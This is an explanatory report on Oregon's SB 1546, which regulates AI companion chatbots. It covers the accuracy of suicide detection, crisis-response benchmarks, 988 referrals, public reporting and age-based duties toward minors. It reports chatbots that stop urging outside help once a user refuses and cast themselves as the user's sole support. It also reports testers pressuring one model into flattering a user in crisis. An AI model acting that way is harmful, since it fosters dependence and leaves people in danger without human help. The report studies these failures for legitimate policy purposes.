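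The assumed 0.15% comes from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, although that was a share of weekly users, not of conversations. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. A detector's error rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, about 40% of harmless conversations with 50 user messages would contain at least one false alarm.

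Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's protocol gives figures that could replace the assumed 90% and 1%. Both companies publish rates for their chatbots' replies, but these are not detection rates, because a chatbot can give a harmless reply without noticing that the user is suicidal. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages that posed a risk and refused none of the harmless ones.

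How much false alarms matter depends on how the operator responds to a flagged message. An unneeded crisis line number takes a few seconds to ignore, although users who see it too often may stop reading it or stop talking about their feelings. A missed message may leave someone in danger with no referral. A low threshold is therefore reasonable for Oregon's referrals, but not for calling the police, since almost nine in ten of those calls in the example would be mistakes.

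### What "evidence-based" could mean

The Act does not define "evidence-based". On the loosest reading, a method qualifies if research and expert advice influenced its design. Anthropic's *Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk* uses the term in roughly this way. It cites in-house expertise, outside consultation, "evidence-based frameworks" and industry practice. It also states that the company regularly evaluates its detection systems, but it gives no error rates. If this satisfies the Act, nearly any company that has consulted experts could comply.

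A stricter reading would require the operator to have tested its detector on messages like those its users send, and to have counted both misses and false alarms. This reading fits the text better, because the Act applies "evidence-based" to the methods for detecting messages and "clinical best practices and expertise" to helping users who remain suicidal. Legislators would have had little reason to use different terms if expertise were enough for both. Gluck also contrasts Oregon's term with Washington's "reasonable methods", which she expects to allow more variation.

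Demanding proof that a detector prevents suicides would be unrealistic. Neither K-Bench nor DistressBench measured what happened to real people, and most operators could not run a trial large enough to detect a change in deaths.

The main difficulty with the stricter reading is the lack of an agreed standard. In May, Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, found that the industry had not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what an appropriate reply would be. Operators can at least use public tests such as VERA-MH, which simulates conversations with people at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response (2026)* reports a human validation study of VERA-MH. A good score would be useful evidence about a chatbot's replies, but an operator that relies on a separate classifier would need to test the classifier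 too.

California has required "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" since January 2026, so its courts may interpret the phrase before Oregon's do. Oregon judges could follow those interpretations but would not have to.

### How chatbots perform on suicidal messages

Most of the recent tests examine the general-purpose models that many companions run on. For DistressBench, published in October 2026, clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Rein and colleagues gave the conversations to 25 models, and a panel of three AI models graded the replies. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%.

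The ranking partly favors longer replies. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those on calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it omitted at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% still offered some route to human help.

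K-Bench, from September 2026, produced higher scores. Vowels and colleagues tested 125 combinations of models and settings, covering 33 models, on 200 simulated patients. Some patients revealed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, drug use or domestic violence, often gradually or indirectly, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Scores for handling these risks ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Models averaged 99.8 for judging a risk once they had recognized it, but 79.9 for asking the questions needed to understand it. The worst combination scored 22 on asking questions.

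Claude Fable 5 scored only 69.4% on DistressBench. Its empty replies counted as zero, but excluding them raises the score only to 75.3%. The contrast with K-Bench probably comes more from the tests' different standards. K-Bench mainly rewards recognizing and exploring a risk, while DistressBench requires specific steps for each situation. AI models graded both tests and mostly agreed with the clinicians. Together, the results suggest that leading models usually recognize a suicidal user and seldom encourage suicide, but often omit something a clinician would have done.

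Companion apps may do worse than the models in both tests, which ran as ordinary assistants without a romantic character whose instructions might conflict with good crisis care. Brewster and colleagues, whom McLean cited to senators, found companions far less reliable than general-purpose chatbots. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, cites tests in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

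### Indirect hints

Chatbots now handle explicit suicidal statements fairly well. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes clear improvement over earlier models when a simulated teenager writes something like "I want to end it". In tests that copied teenagers' often vague language and gradual disclosure, most chatbots offered crisis resources. The review also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. Common Sense Media found in 2026 that Claude offered crisis resources when a teenager signaled danger, but often misjudged whether to listen, give information or refer the teenager elsewhere.

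Transluce reached a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but some still struggled to handle suicide in creative writing and role-play, which are common on companion apps. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, said models have trouble recognizing veiled signs of distress in long conversations, according to InternetUA.

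This seems to conflict with K-Bench, where the best models did well with patients who disclosed their thoughts gradually. But K-Bench's conversations ended after 20 turns, and an AI model played every patient. Clark's test, in which some chatbots missed a euphemism for suicide, was harder because a psychiatrist pressed the chatbots to agree with him.

### Long conversations

Companion users may talk for months, so results from single messages can be misleading. The scores in this table can't be compared across rows, because Rein and colleagues counted criteria met and Anthropic counted acceptable responses.

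| Test | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues, average of 25 models | 74.2% | 68.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 through the API | 99.3% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 in its consumer app | 100% | 94% |

Anthropic's 60% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, but the drop from 99.3% is too large to be chance. Part of the drop may reflect a stricter standard, since the longer test required the model to behave appropriately throughout, while the single-message test required only a harmless reply. Rein and colleagues also warn that their longer conversations may have been harder. Nearly all of them contained just three user messages, so they show little about a relationship that lasts for months.

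In a separate experiment, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to make it misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to flatter or agree with a user in crisis. This shows that persistent pressure can make one inexpensive model misbehave, but not how often ordinary users get such replies.

Companies have made progress on long conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. A companion chatbot needs to be able to recover from earlier bad replies because its stored history may include them.

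### Apps, APIs and outdated results

The difference between 60% and 94% for the same Claude model comes from instructions Anthropic adds in its own app. A small company that builds a companion through the API does not get those instructions automatically.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference for factual and advice questions. They asked five models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, for 30,000 replies. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. The models directly answered 80.1% of high-risk questions through the API and 48.4% in the apps. For questions in the highest risk category, the rates were 24.8% through the API and 4.6% in the apps.

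The API tests included no added instructions, so a companion with sensible instructions would probably fall between the two rates. But Vowels and colleagues found that instructions do not reliably help. Telling a model to act therapeutically improved its handling of risk in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37, with the largest gains among weak models. An operator therefore has to test the finished companion, including its character, and cannot rely on the model developer's scores.

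These results also go out of date quickly. By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all replaced the leading models in these tests.

| Company | Models tested | Leading public model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 4 |

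A newer model is not always better at this task. Claude Fable 5.1 outscored Fable 5 on DistressBench because it returned fewer empty replies, but it did slightly worse in the conversations that both models answered. Companion apps may keep running an older or cheaper model long after its developer has released a better one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model on DistressBench, met only 20% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis. An operator that built its companion on such a model would be unlikely to meet Oregon's requirement without a separate detector.

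## Crisis referrals, further help and public reporting

When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the Oregon Legislature's final text requires the AI companion to provide a referral to 988, contact information for it and a hyperlink. Only urging the user to talk to someone does not meet this requirement. If the user keeps expressing such thoughts, the companion must do more.

### The first referral

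The simplest way to comply is to send a single message with the 988 number, a link and a note that the line also takes texts and online chats. Users can't tap a spoken link, so the operator of a voice companion could show the link on the screen while the companion says the number.

If the operator identifies a user as under 25, the protocol must allow a referral to a youthline instead, but the companion never has to make one. The Act doesn't define "identifies", though an age the user gave at sign-up would presumably count.

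A youthline may suit a young person who would rather talk to someone near their own age. But a 24-year-old might feel out of place on a teen-to-teen line such as YouthLine. The Act also does not require the youthline to be open when the companion refers someone to it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. An operator can avoid these problems by giving both numbers.

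In Oregon, either referral is likely to lead to Lines for Life, which proposed the bill. It runs YouthLine and answers 988 for most of the state, according to its press release (Lines for Life, 2026).

Young people who follow a referral may doubt that they have reached a human. Dwight Holton told lawmakers that the first thing a young person in crisis asks YouthLine's volunteers is "How do I know you're not AI?" He added that the question is not easy to answer, Willamette Week reported. Someone who has just left a companion chatbot has particular reason to ask, because a volunteer's texts look much like the chatbot's. A phone call might reassure some people more than a text.

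### Three versions of the next step

Legislators twice changed what should happen besides the first referral.

| Version | Where to refer the user | What else had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | A suicide hotline, crisis agency or similar service | Interrupt the conversation immediately |
| Senate | 988, or optionally a youthline if under 25 | Repeat the referral until the user stops expressing such thoughts, and provide additional intervention |
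| Final, after the House amendment | Same as the Senate version | Provide additional intervention based on clinical best practices and expertise |

An interruption would have stopped a companion chatbot from making things worse, but it could also have cut off someone who had just confided in it. The Oregon Legislature's first draft did not say how long the interruption should last or what should follow. California legislators have considered a more precise rule. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026) describes an April version of a bill that would require a chatbot to show a warning and refer the user to 988 after a "credible crisis expression", and to pause after a second one within 72 hours.

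The Senate version would have let the conversation continue but required a referral each time a user expressed suicidal thoughts, so a user who did so in 20 messages would have received 20 referrals. Under the Oregon Legislature's text of that version, once a user under 25 stopped expressing such thoughts, the companion would have had to follow the rules for minors, even if the user was 24.

The House removed both requirements and left the next step to clinical expertise. Nieubuurt's staff summary gives no reason for the change. Summaries by Miller Nash and Baker Botts still list interrupting the conversation as a duty, though this is no longer required.

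### What could count as additional intervention

The Act does not define "additional intervention", and Gluck finds it unclear whether operators must do more than provide resources. The word "additional" suggests that they must. The Senate version also listed repeated referrals and additional intervention separately, so repeating the 988 number is probably not enough.

SB 1546 requires the companion itself to provide the intervention, so an operator could not rely only on employees who read the conversation the next day. The operator must also use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what the companion does. In a lawsuit, it would want to show which clinicians it consulted and what guidance they followed.

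Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that neither laws nor current testing frameworks specify how a chatbot should respond when a user refuses a referral. Operators will have to adapt methods that clinicians developed for people.

One candidate is gatekeeper training, which teaches people without clinical backgrounds to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with it. Persuasion depends on finding out what is stopping the person. If a teenager won't call 988 because their parents would overhear, a companion chatbot that asks why, instead of only repeating the number, can suggest texting 988.

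A companion chatbot could also help the user make a short safety plan that lists warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates and recommended "bridge conversations" that gradually prepare the user to approach another person. The chatbot might ask who the user could see tomorrow, or help them practice what to say.

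A companion chatbot has an advantage here because it may remember from earlier chats whom the user trusts, such as an aunt. But gatekeeper training aims to connect people with others, while a company may have designed its companion to be the user's closest confidant.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten referrals and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbot gave a referral in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations and nearly always named a specific service.

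These disclosures were explicit, which probably made the test easier. Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources.

The chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues behaved very differently from one another after the first refusal. This table shows seven of them, and its last three columns give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

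| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to getting help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 78.1% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
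| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The Senate version of the bill would have favored Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept repeating its referral. The final text may favor Claude Opus 5.5, which asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal. Neither would do well by the standards of gatekeeper training. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

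The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 first gave crisis line numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same reply but no longer recommended outside help. A lonely person might find this comforting and also conclude that they need nobody else.

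The chatbots recommended help somewhat more persistently when the danger was greater. After a user disclosed an intention to act, the chatbots kept recommending help through an average of 4.27 refusals, compared with 3.01 after a passive wish to be dead. When the user changed the subject, they brought up help again in 68.4% of conversations about intent and 40.0% of those about a passive wish.

Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five of the chatbots, and in every pair the newer version gave up after fewer refusals. For the two OpenAI pairs, the average fell by about half. The researchers could not tell why. They tested the models through an API, without added instructions or a companion's character, and their simulated user never explained or softened a refusal. A finished companion might therefore respond differently.

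### Trusted contacts, human reviewers and privacy

An operator could also contact someone the user knows. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact to ChatGPT. The user names a person in advance, and ChatGPT alerts that person if it detects a serious safety risk.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that few people would come across the feature by chance. The app had never told the reporter or her editor about it, and did not mention it to a colleague who signed up for the first time. When the colleague asked about it aloud, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

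Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, said people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and she was not sure a bot could help them get past that and reach out. An operator in Oregon could not rely on such a feature alone, because it does nothing for users who have not set it up.

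The companion could also transfer the conversation to a trained employee. This would give the user human help without a phone call, but it would be expensive to offer at all hours.

All of these measures reduce users' privacy. A safety plan records names and warning signs, and a friend or relative who receives an alert learns of a crisis the user may have kept secret. The Act bars personal information from the annual report but sets no rules for how operators store or share these records, although other privacy laws may apply.

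Automatic alerts could also make people less candid. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis. About a third turned to AI because they feared human judgment, and about a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. One respondent was LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived in what they called a homophobic area. An automatic alert to their family could have seriously harmed them.

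Some users will stop disclosing a crisis if they learn that the operator may contact a relative or a stranger about it, and nothing will then prompt the chatbot to refer them to 988. Operators can reduce this risk by asking permission before contacting anyone, except perhaps when the danger is immediate.

### Whether crisis lines help

The most prominent evidence for 988 is an April 2026 study by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues. They used earlier trends to predict how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide between July 2022, when 988 launched, and December 2024. They predicted 39,901 deaths, but 35,529 occurred, 11% fewer, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). News reports often described these as deaths of teenagers and young adults, but the study included people up to 34, according to HealthDay's *Launch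 of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides*.

*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) describes several checks the researchers made. The reduction was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use 988, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, deaths were 18.2% below the prediction, compared with 10.6% in states with low uptake.

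The difference between states is better evidence that 988 reduced deaths, because it compares places where people used the line more with places where they used it less. But deaths were well below the prediction even where use was low, so something else may also have contributed to the decline. The researchers could not say that 988 was the only cause.

Holton went further in a statement from Lines for Life, saying the research "makes clear that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide", but the study compared death rates across whole populations and did not follow the people who called.

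The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in different ways. This relief can be valuable even if it doesn't last. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 high-risk young people who had called a Chinese hotline. Within 12 months, 16.8% of them had engaged in a suicidal act. The study had no comparison group of similar people who did not call, so this figure doesn't show that the hotline failed, but it does show that many high-risk callers need help after the call.

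There is less evidence for youth peer lines. The services named in the review are general crisis lines and one for veterans, so its findings may not apply to lines staffed by teenage volunteers. Peers might be easier to talk to but less experienced with severe crises. A study would have to compare them with adult counselors to find out which matters more.

A referral also helps only if someone is available to answer. The federal budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $534.6 million for 988 and a projection of 11 million contacts, but experts told Shastri that federal and state funding still fell short of the need. The government closed 988's specialized line for LGBTQ+ youth in summer 2025, and in April 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said his department was working to restore it.

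### Whether people follow a chatbot's referral

Even an effective crisis line can help only people who contact it, and none of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline after talking to the chatbot, including those it had repeatedly urged to do so. One respondent wrote that they became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and that they eventually went to sleep.

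This survey cannot provide a reliable rate for suicidal users. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, most were satisfied with the chatbot they had used, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. More than half had never tried a helpline.

Research on internet searches suggests the same. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) showed people who searched for crisis-related terms advertisements that led to a suicide hotline number. Nepal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that only a minority of people call. They also note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

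A referral may still be worthwhile if few people use it, because it costs almost nothing to provide and a single call could save a life. People can also find help in other ways. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents took some other constructive step after talking to the chatbot. About a fifth sought professional care, slightly fewer talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. The survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have done the same without the chatbot.

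If most people ignore the 988 number, much of the Act's benefit will depend on what the chatbot does next. Legislators gave operators the least guidance on that step.

### The published protocol and the yearly count

Each operator must publish the details of its protocol on its website, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. A useful protocol would explain what triggers a referral, what the companion does if the user refuses, and whether a human ever reads the conversation. Users could then decide what to confide, and researchers could test whether the companion behaves as the operator promised. Publishing the exact trigger phrases would be less wise, since people who want to avoid detection could learn them.

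By December 31 of each year, the operator must also post a report with its protocol and the number of referrals it gave during "the calendar year preceding the report". The first report is due by the end of 2027 and covers 2026, before the Act applied. An operator could reasonably report zero for that year because it gave no referrals under the Act. A full count for 2027 may not be due until December 31, 2028, nearly two years after the first referrals under the Act.

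California's first figures should be more useful because the duty to give referrals was already in force there throughout 2026. Operators must begin reporting on July 1, 2027.

The states also differ in where operators report the figures. California operators report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online, while Washington operators publish the count on their websites and in their apps, according to Gluck. Oregon's introduced bill would have sent reports to the Oregon Health Authority, which could have set a standard format and would have published a yearly summary. The Senate changed the bill to have operators post their reports on any publicly accessible website instead. Anyone who wants a statewide total will therefore have to identify every operator, find its report and add up figures that may not be comparable.

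The final text does not assign any agency to receive the reports or measure the law's real-world impact. Lines for Life's press release on the May signing ceremony still said that reports would go to the Oregon Health Authority and would let Oregon measure that impact.

The Act does not specify whether the report should count only referrals of users in Oregon. The report covers referrals under a subsection that begins with access for "users in this state", which suggests that it should. But a company that gives referrals nationwide might publish one national figure, and readers could not tell how much of it came from Oregon. Operators could avoid this confusion by stating which users they counted.

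### What a higher count could mean

The report must give the number of referrals, not the number of people who received them, so one user who receives ten referrals in an evening could add ten to the total. In Nepal and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help about 11 times per conversation before the subject changed, and Claude Opus 5.5 about once. If each recommendation counted as a referral, 100 identical conversations would produce about 1,100 referrals for Gemini and about 100 for Claude.

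A referral count can also double for several other reasons. This hypothetical example assumes that the companion gives one referral to each user whose suicidal thoughts it detects and never raises a false alarm.

| Situation | Users | Share with suicidal messages | Share of those detected | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 1% | 45% | 450 |
| Twice as many users | 200,000 | 1% | 45% | 900 |
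| Twice as much distress | 100,000 | 2% | 45% | 900 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 900 |

Someone who saw only the figure of 900 could not tell whether the business had grown, the crisis had worsened, or the detector had improved or begun raising more false alarms. Helpline records are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Loneliness and emotional support helpline use in Spain* examined 20 years of contacts and found that the proportions involving suicidal crises were highest in the most recent years. Its data could not separate greater need from changes in the service's visibility, how staff recorded calls, or how the helpline was organized.

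A low count is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the operator has few users, that few of them are in distress, or that the chatbot misses most warning signs. Publishing the count may also give operators a reason to keep it low, because a headline about thousands of suicidal users would hurt their business. They could lower it by raising the detection threshold, which would leave more people without a referral.

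Operators could make the figure much more informative by adding the number of active users, the number of different people they referred and any changes to the detector during the year. They could also count how many people tapped the link to 988, although a tap does not prove that someone got help, and recording taps would create more sensitive data. The Act does not require operators to report any of this information.

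## Extra duties when the user is a minor

SB 1546 limits what an AI companion may say to a minor much more than what it may say to an adult. An operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor must take steps to stop the companion from flirting, claiming to be human, or making the user feel guilty for leaving, among other things. The operator must also disclose that the output is artificial and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

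The Act does not define "minor", but courts will almost certainly use 18, Oregon's general age of majority. The option of a youthline referral, however, extends to users under 25.

### What gives an operator reason to believe

The bill as introduced used only "has reason to believe". The Senate added "knows", which changed little, since an operator that knows a user is a minor also has reason to believe it.

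The phrase "reason to believe" resembles "reason to know", a standard term in American injury law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a person has reason to know a fact if they have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" is stricter, because it includes facts that a careful person would have found out. If Oregon judges treat "reason to believe" like "reason to know", an operator will have to draw sensible conclusions from the information it has, but won't have to collect more information.

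Gluck expects the standard to require companies to act when behavior and context suggest that a user is a minor. That depends partly on whether messages no employee has read count as the operator's information. They probably do, because the operator's software stores them and uses them to personalize the chat. If they didn't, an operator could avoid the duties by making sure no employee read the messages.

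In the easiest case, a user types "I'm 14", which gives the operator reason to believe the user is a minor even if the account has an adult's birthdate. The software still has to distinguish this from "when I was 14" or a line in a story.

Mentioning homework is much weaker evidence that a user is a minor, because college students also have homework and parents help their children with it. A user who mentions an eighth-grade algebra test is more likely to be a minor, and even more likely if they also complain that their mother took their phone away. The Act does not specify how much of this evidence is enough.

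An operator may also use software that estimates how likely a user is to be a minor. A score of 95% would give the operator reason to believe that the user is a minor, while a score of 2% would not. A score of 40% is less clear, because a person can have reason to believe something even when it is probably false. An operator that ignored every score below 90% would have trouble defending that choice.

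A 13-year-old who enters a false adult birthdate and gives no other sign of their age gets no extra protection, because the operator has no reason to doubt the date. If the same user later mentions being in seventh grade, the operator can no longer rely on that birthdate. An adult can also appear to be a minor, as McLean did when she opened a Character.AI account with a birthdate that made her 13. An operator in Oregon would have to apply the protections to such an account until it had good evidence that the user was an adult.

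### Thresholds in California and Washington

| Law | When the protections for minors apply | Duty to determine age |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | None |
| California, SB 243 | The operator knows the user is a minor | None |
| Washington | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | None |
| California, Adam's Law | The operator has determined that the user is a child, or has not determined users' ages | Determine every user's age or protect everyone |

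Under California's SB 243, an operator could argue that a user's mention of eighth-grade algebra created no duty because it led the operator only to suspect, not to know, that the user was a minor. That argument would fail in Oregon if the evidence as a whole indicated that the user was a minor.

Washington's second trigger applies whatever the individual user's age (Mayer Brown, 2026). If a company markets a cartoon-animal companion to 12-year-olds, Washington's protections cover everyone who uses it. In Oregon, that marketing would give the operator reason to believe that most users were minors, but the operator could treat a user as an adult if it had good evidence that they were one. Oregon's rule better protects a teenager who uses a companion meant for adults and reveals their age only through hints. Gluck notes that Washington's law does not define "directed to" minors and gives no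 agency the power to clarify the term.

Oregon's threshold is common. Tobey and colleagues found that most of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots apply their protections for minors when a company knows or has reason to know a user's age.

### California's Adam's Law

California has since moved away from this approach with SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator can no longer avoid the duties to children by not knowing a user's age.

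An operator that admits children must turn off the companion's long-term memory and push notifications by default. It must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a long list of chatbot behaviors, including simulated romantic interest, disproportionate flattery, and claims to be conscious or capable of emotion. They must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and arrange independent audits, the first by 2029. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million do not need audits until 2032.

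Eichen and Leong point out that an operator can avoid most of these duties by identifying minors and excluding them. It then only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Some companies may decide that serving teenagers is not worth the expense.

Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027, but the law takes effect on January 1, the same day as Oregon's. It also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors, as the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) confirms, and sets no later date for that deletion. California therefore seems to have left a six-month gap in which neither set of protections applies. Companies have little reason to remove safeguards they will soon need again, but a family suing over something that happened in those months might find that no California rule for minors applied.

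### Whether Oregon requires age checks

Oregon's final text does not require operators to ask for a birthdate, estimate a user's age or check identification, and a court is unlikely to add such a requirement. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia does so only where this is proportionate to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

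This seems to reward operators that learn as little as possible about their users. But an AI companion by definition remembers personal conversations, so its operator will usually have a good deal of evidence about a regular user's age, even if it never asked.

An operator that does not want to sort users by age can give everyone the protections for minors. This would be fairly easy for a friendship app, but not for a company that sells romantic companions to adults.

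California's Digital Age Assurance Act may also affect what operators know about users in Oregon. It requires operating systems to collect a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, to apps that request it. Under California law, an app developer that receives the bracket has actual knowledge of the user's age range. If device makers send the same signal from phones in Oregon, an operator that receives an under-18 bracket will at least have reason to believe the user is a minor.

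### The accuracy and privacy of age estimation

Asking for a birthdate is cheap and private, but anyone can lie. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed rules for social media reject self-declared age, and that these rules will also apply to chatbots when a device sends no usable age signal. The device signal is accurate only if someone entered the correct age when setting up the device, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult.

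The proposed rules allow companies to estimate age from a face. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software misjudged people's ages by about three years on average in a set of visa photos. Newer software may do better. An error of that size makes the software unreliable for telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, though it can usually tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old. A company can ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for more proof, but many young adults would then have to show identification.

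Software can also predict age from how people write and when they are online. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 100,000 users are minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors and 10% of the adults. It would flag 9,000 minors and 9,000 adults, and miss 1,000 minors. A flagged user would have a 50% chance of being a minor, which is probably enough to give the operator reason to believe the user is one. Half the people who received the protections would then be adults.

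Those adults could lose romantic features they had paid for, or have to prove their age to get them back. Submitting an identity document would reveal their legal name to a company that may already hold their most private conversations. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos, which were used to review appeals about age. Predicting age from conversations avoids collecting documents, but it requires the operator to analyze those conversations for an additional purpose.

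California's proposed rules also allow cryptographic checks, which can confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else about them. Another organization would normally have to verify the person's age first, but the companion's operator would never see the document used to prove it.

### When the later duties apply

The Oregon Legislature's final text sets out the duties to minors in three paragraphs. Paragraph (a) applies when an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. It requires the operator to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person think the companion is human. The other two paragraphs contain the remaining duties, and both begin with "In the circumstances described in paragraph (a)".

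The most natural reading is that these duties apply when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. But Troutman Pepper Locke lists the human-seeming statements and then writes that the later duties apply "if the above circumstances" occur. That suggests a narrower reading, in which the duties apply only after the operator's companion has made such a statement.

The bill's history supports the broader reading. In the introduced version, paragraph (a) contained the disclosures and break reminders for minors and didn't mention human-seeming statements. The only circumstance it described was the operator having reason to believe that the user was a minor. The Oregon Legislature's text of the Senate version shows that the Senate put a new rule about human-seeming statements in paragraph (a) and moved the disclosures and reminders to paragraph (b), but kept the old cross-reference.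 The staff summaries by Hart and Nieubuurt also treat all of the extra duties as depending on the user's age. Neither committee adopted these summaries, so they are only modest evidence of what legislators intended.

The narrower reading would also produce strange results that a court is very unlikely to accept. An operator that prevented human-seeming statements would never have to remind a teenager to take a break. It could even let the companion send a 14-year-old sexually explicit images without violating this Act.

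### Reasonable measures and guaranteed results

The duties to minors require an operator to make a reasonable effort, except for the disclosure and the break reminder, which require a particular result.

| Subject | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure that the output is artificial | Cause the companion to give it |
| Break reminder at least every three hours | Cause the companion to give it |
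| Human-seeming statements, including emotional dependence and romance | Take reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Sexually explicit images and suggestions | Cause the companion to use reasonable measures against them |
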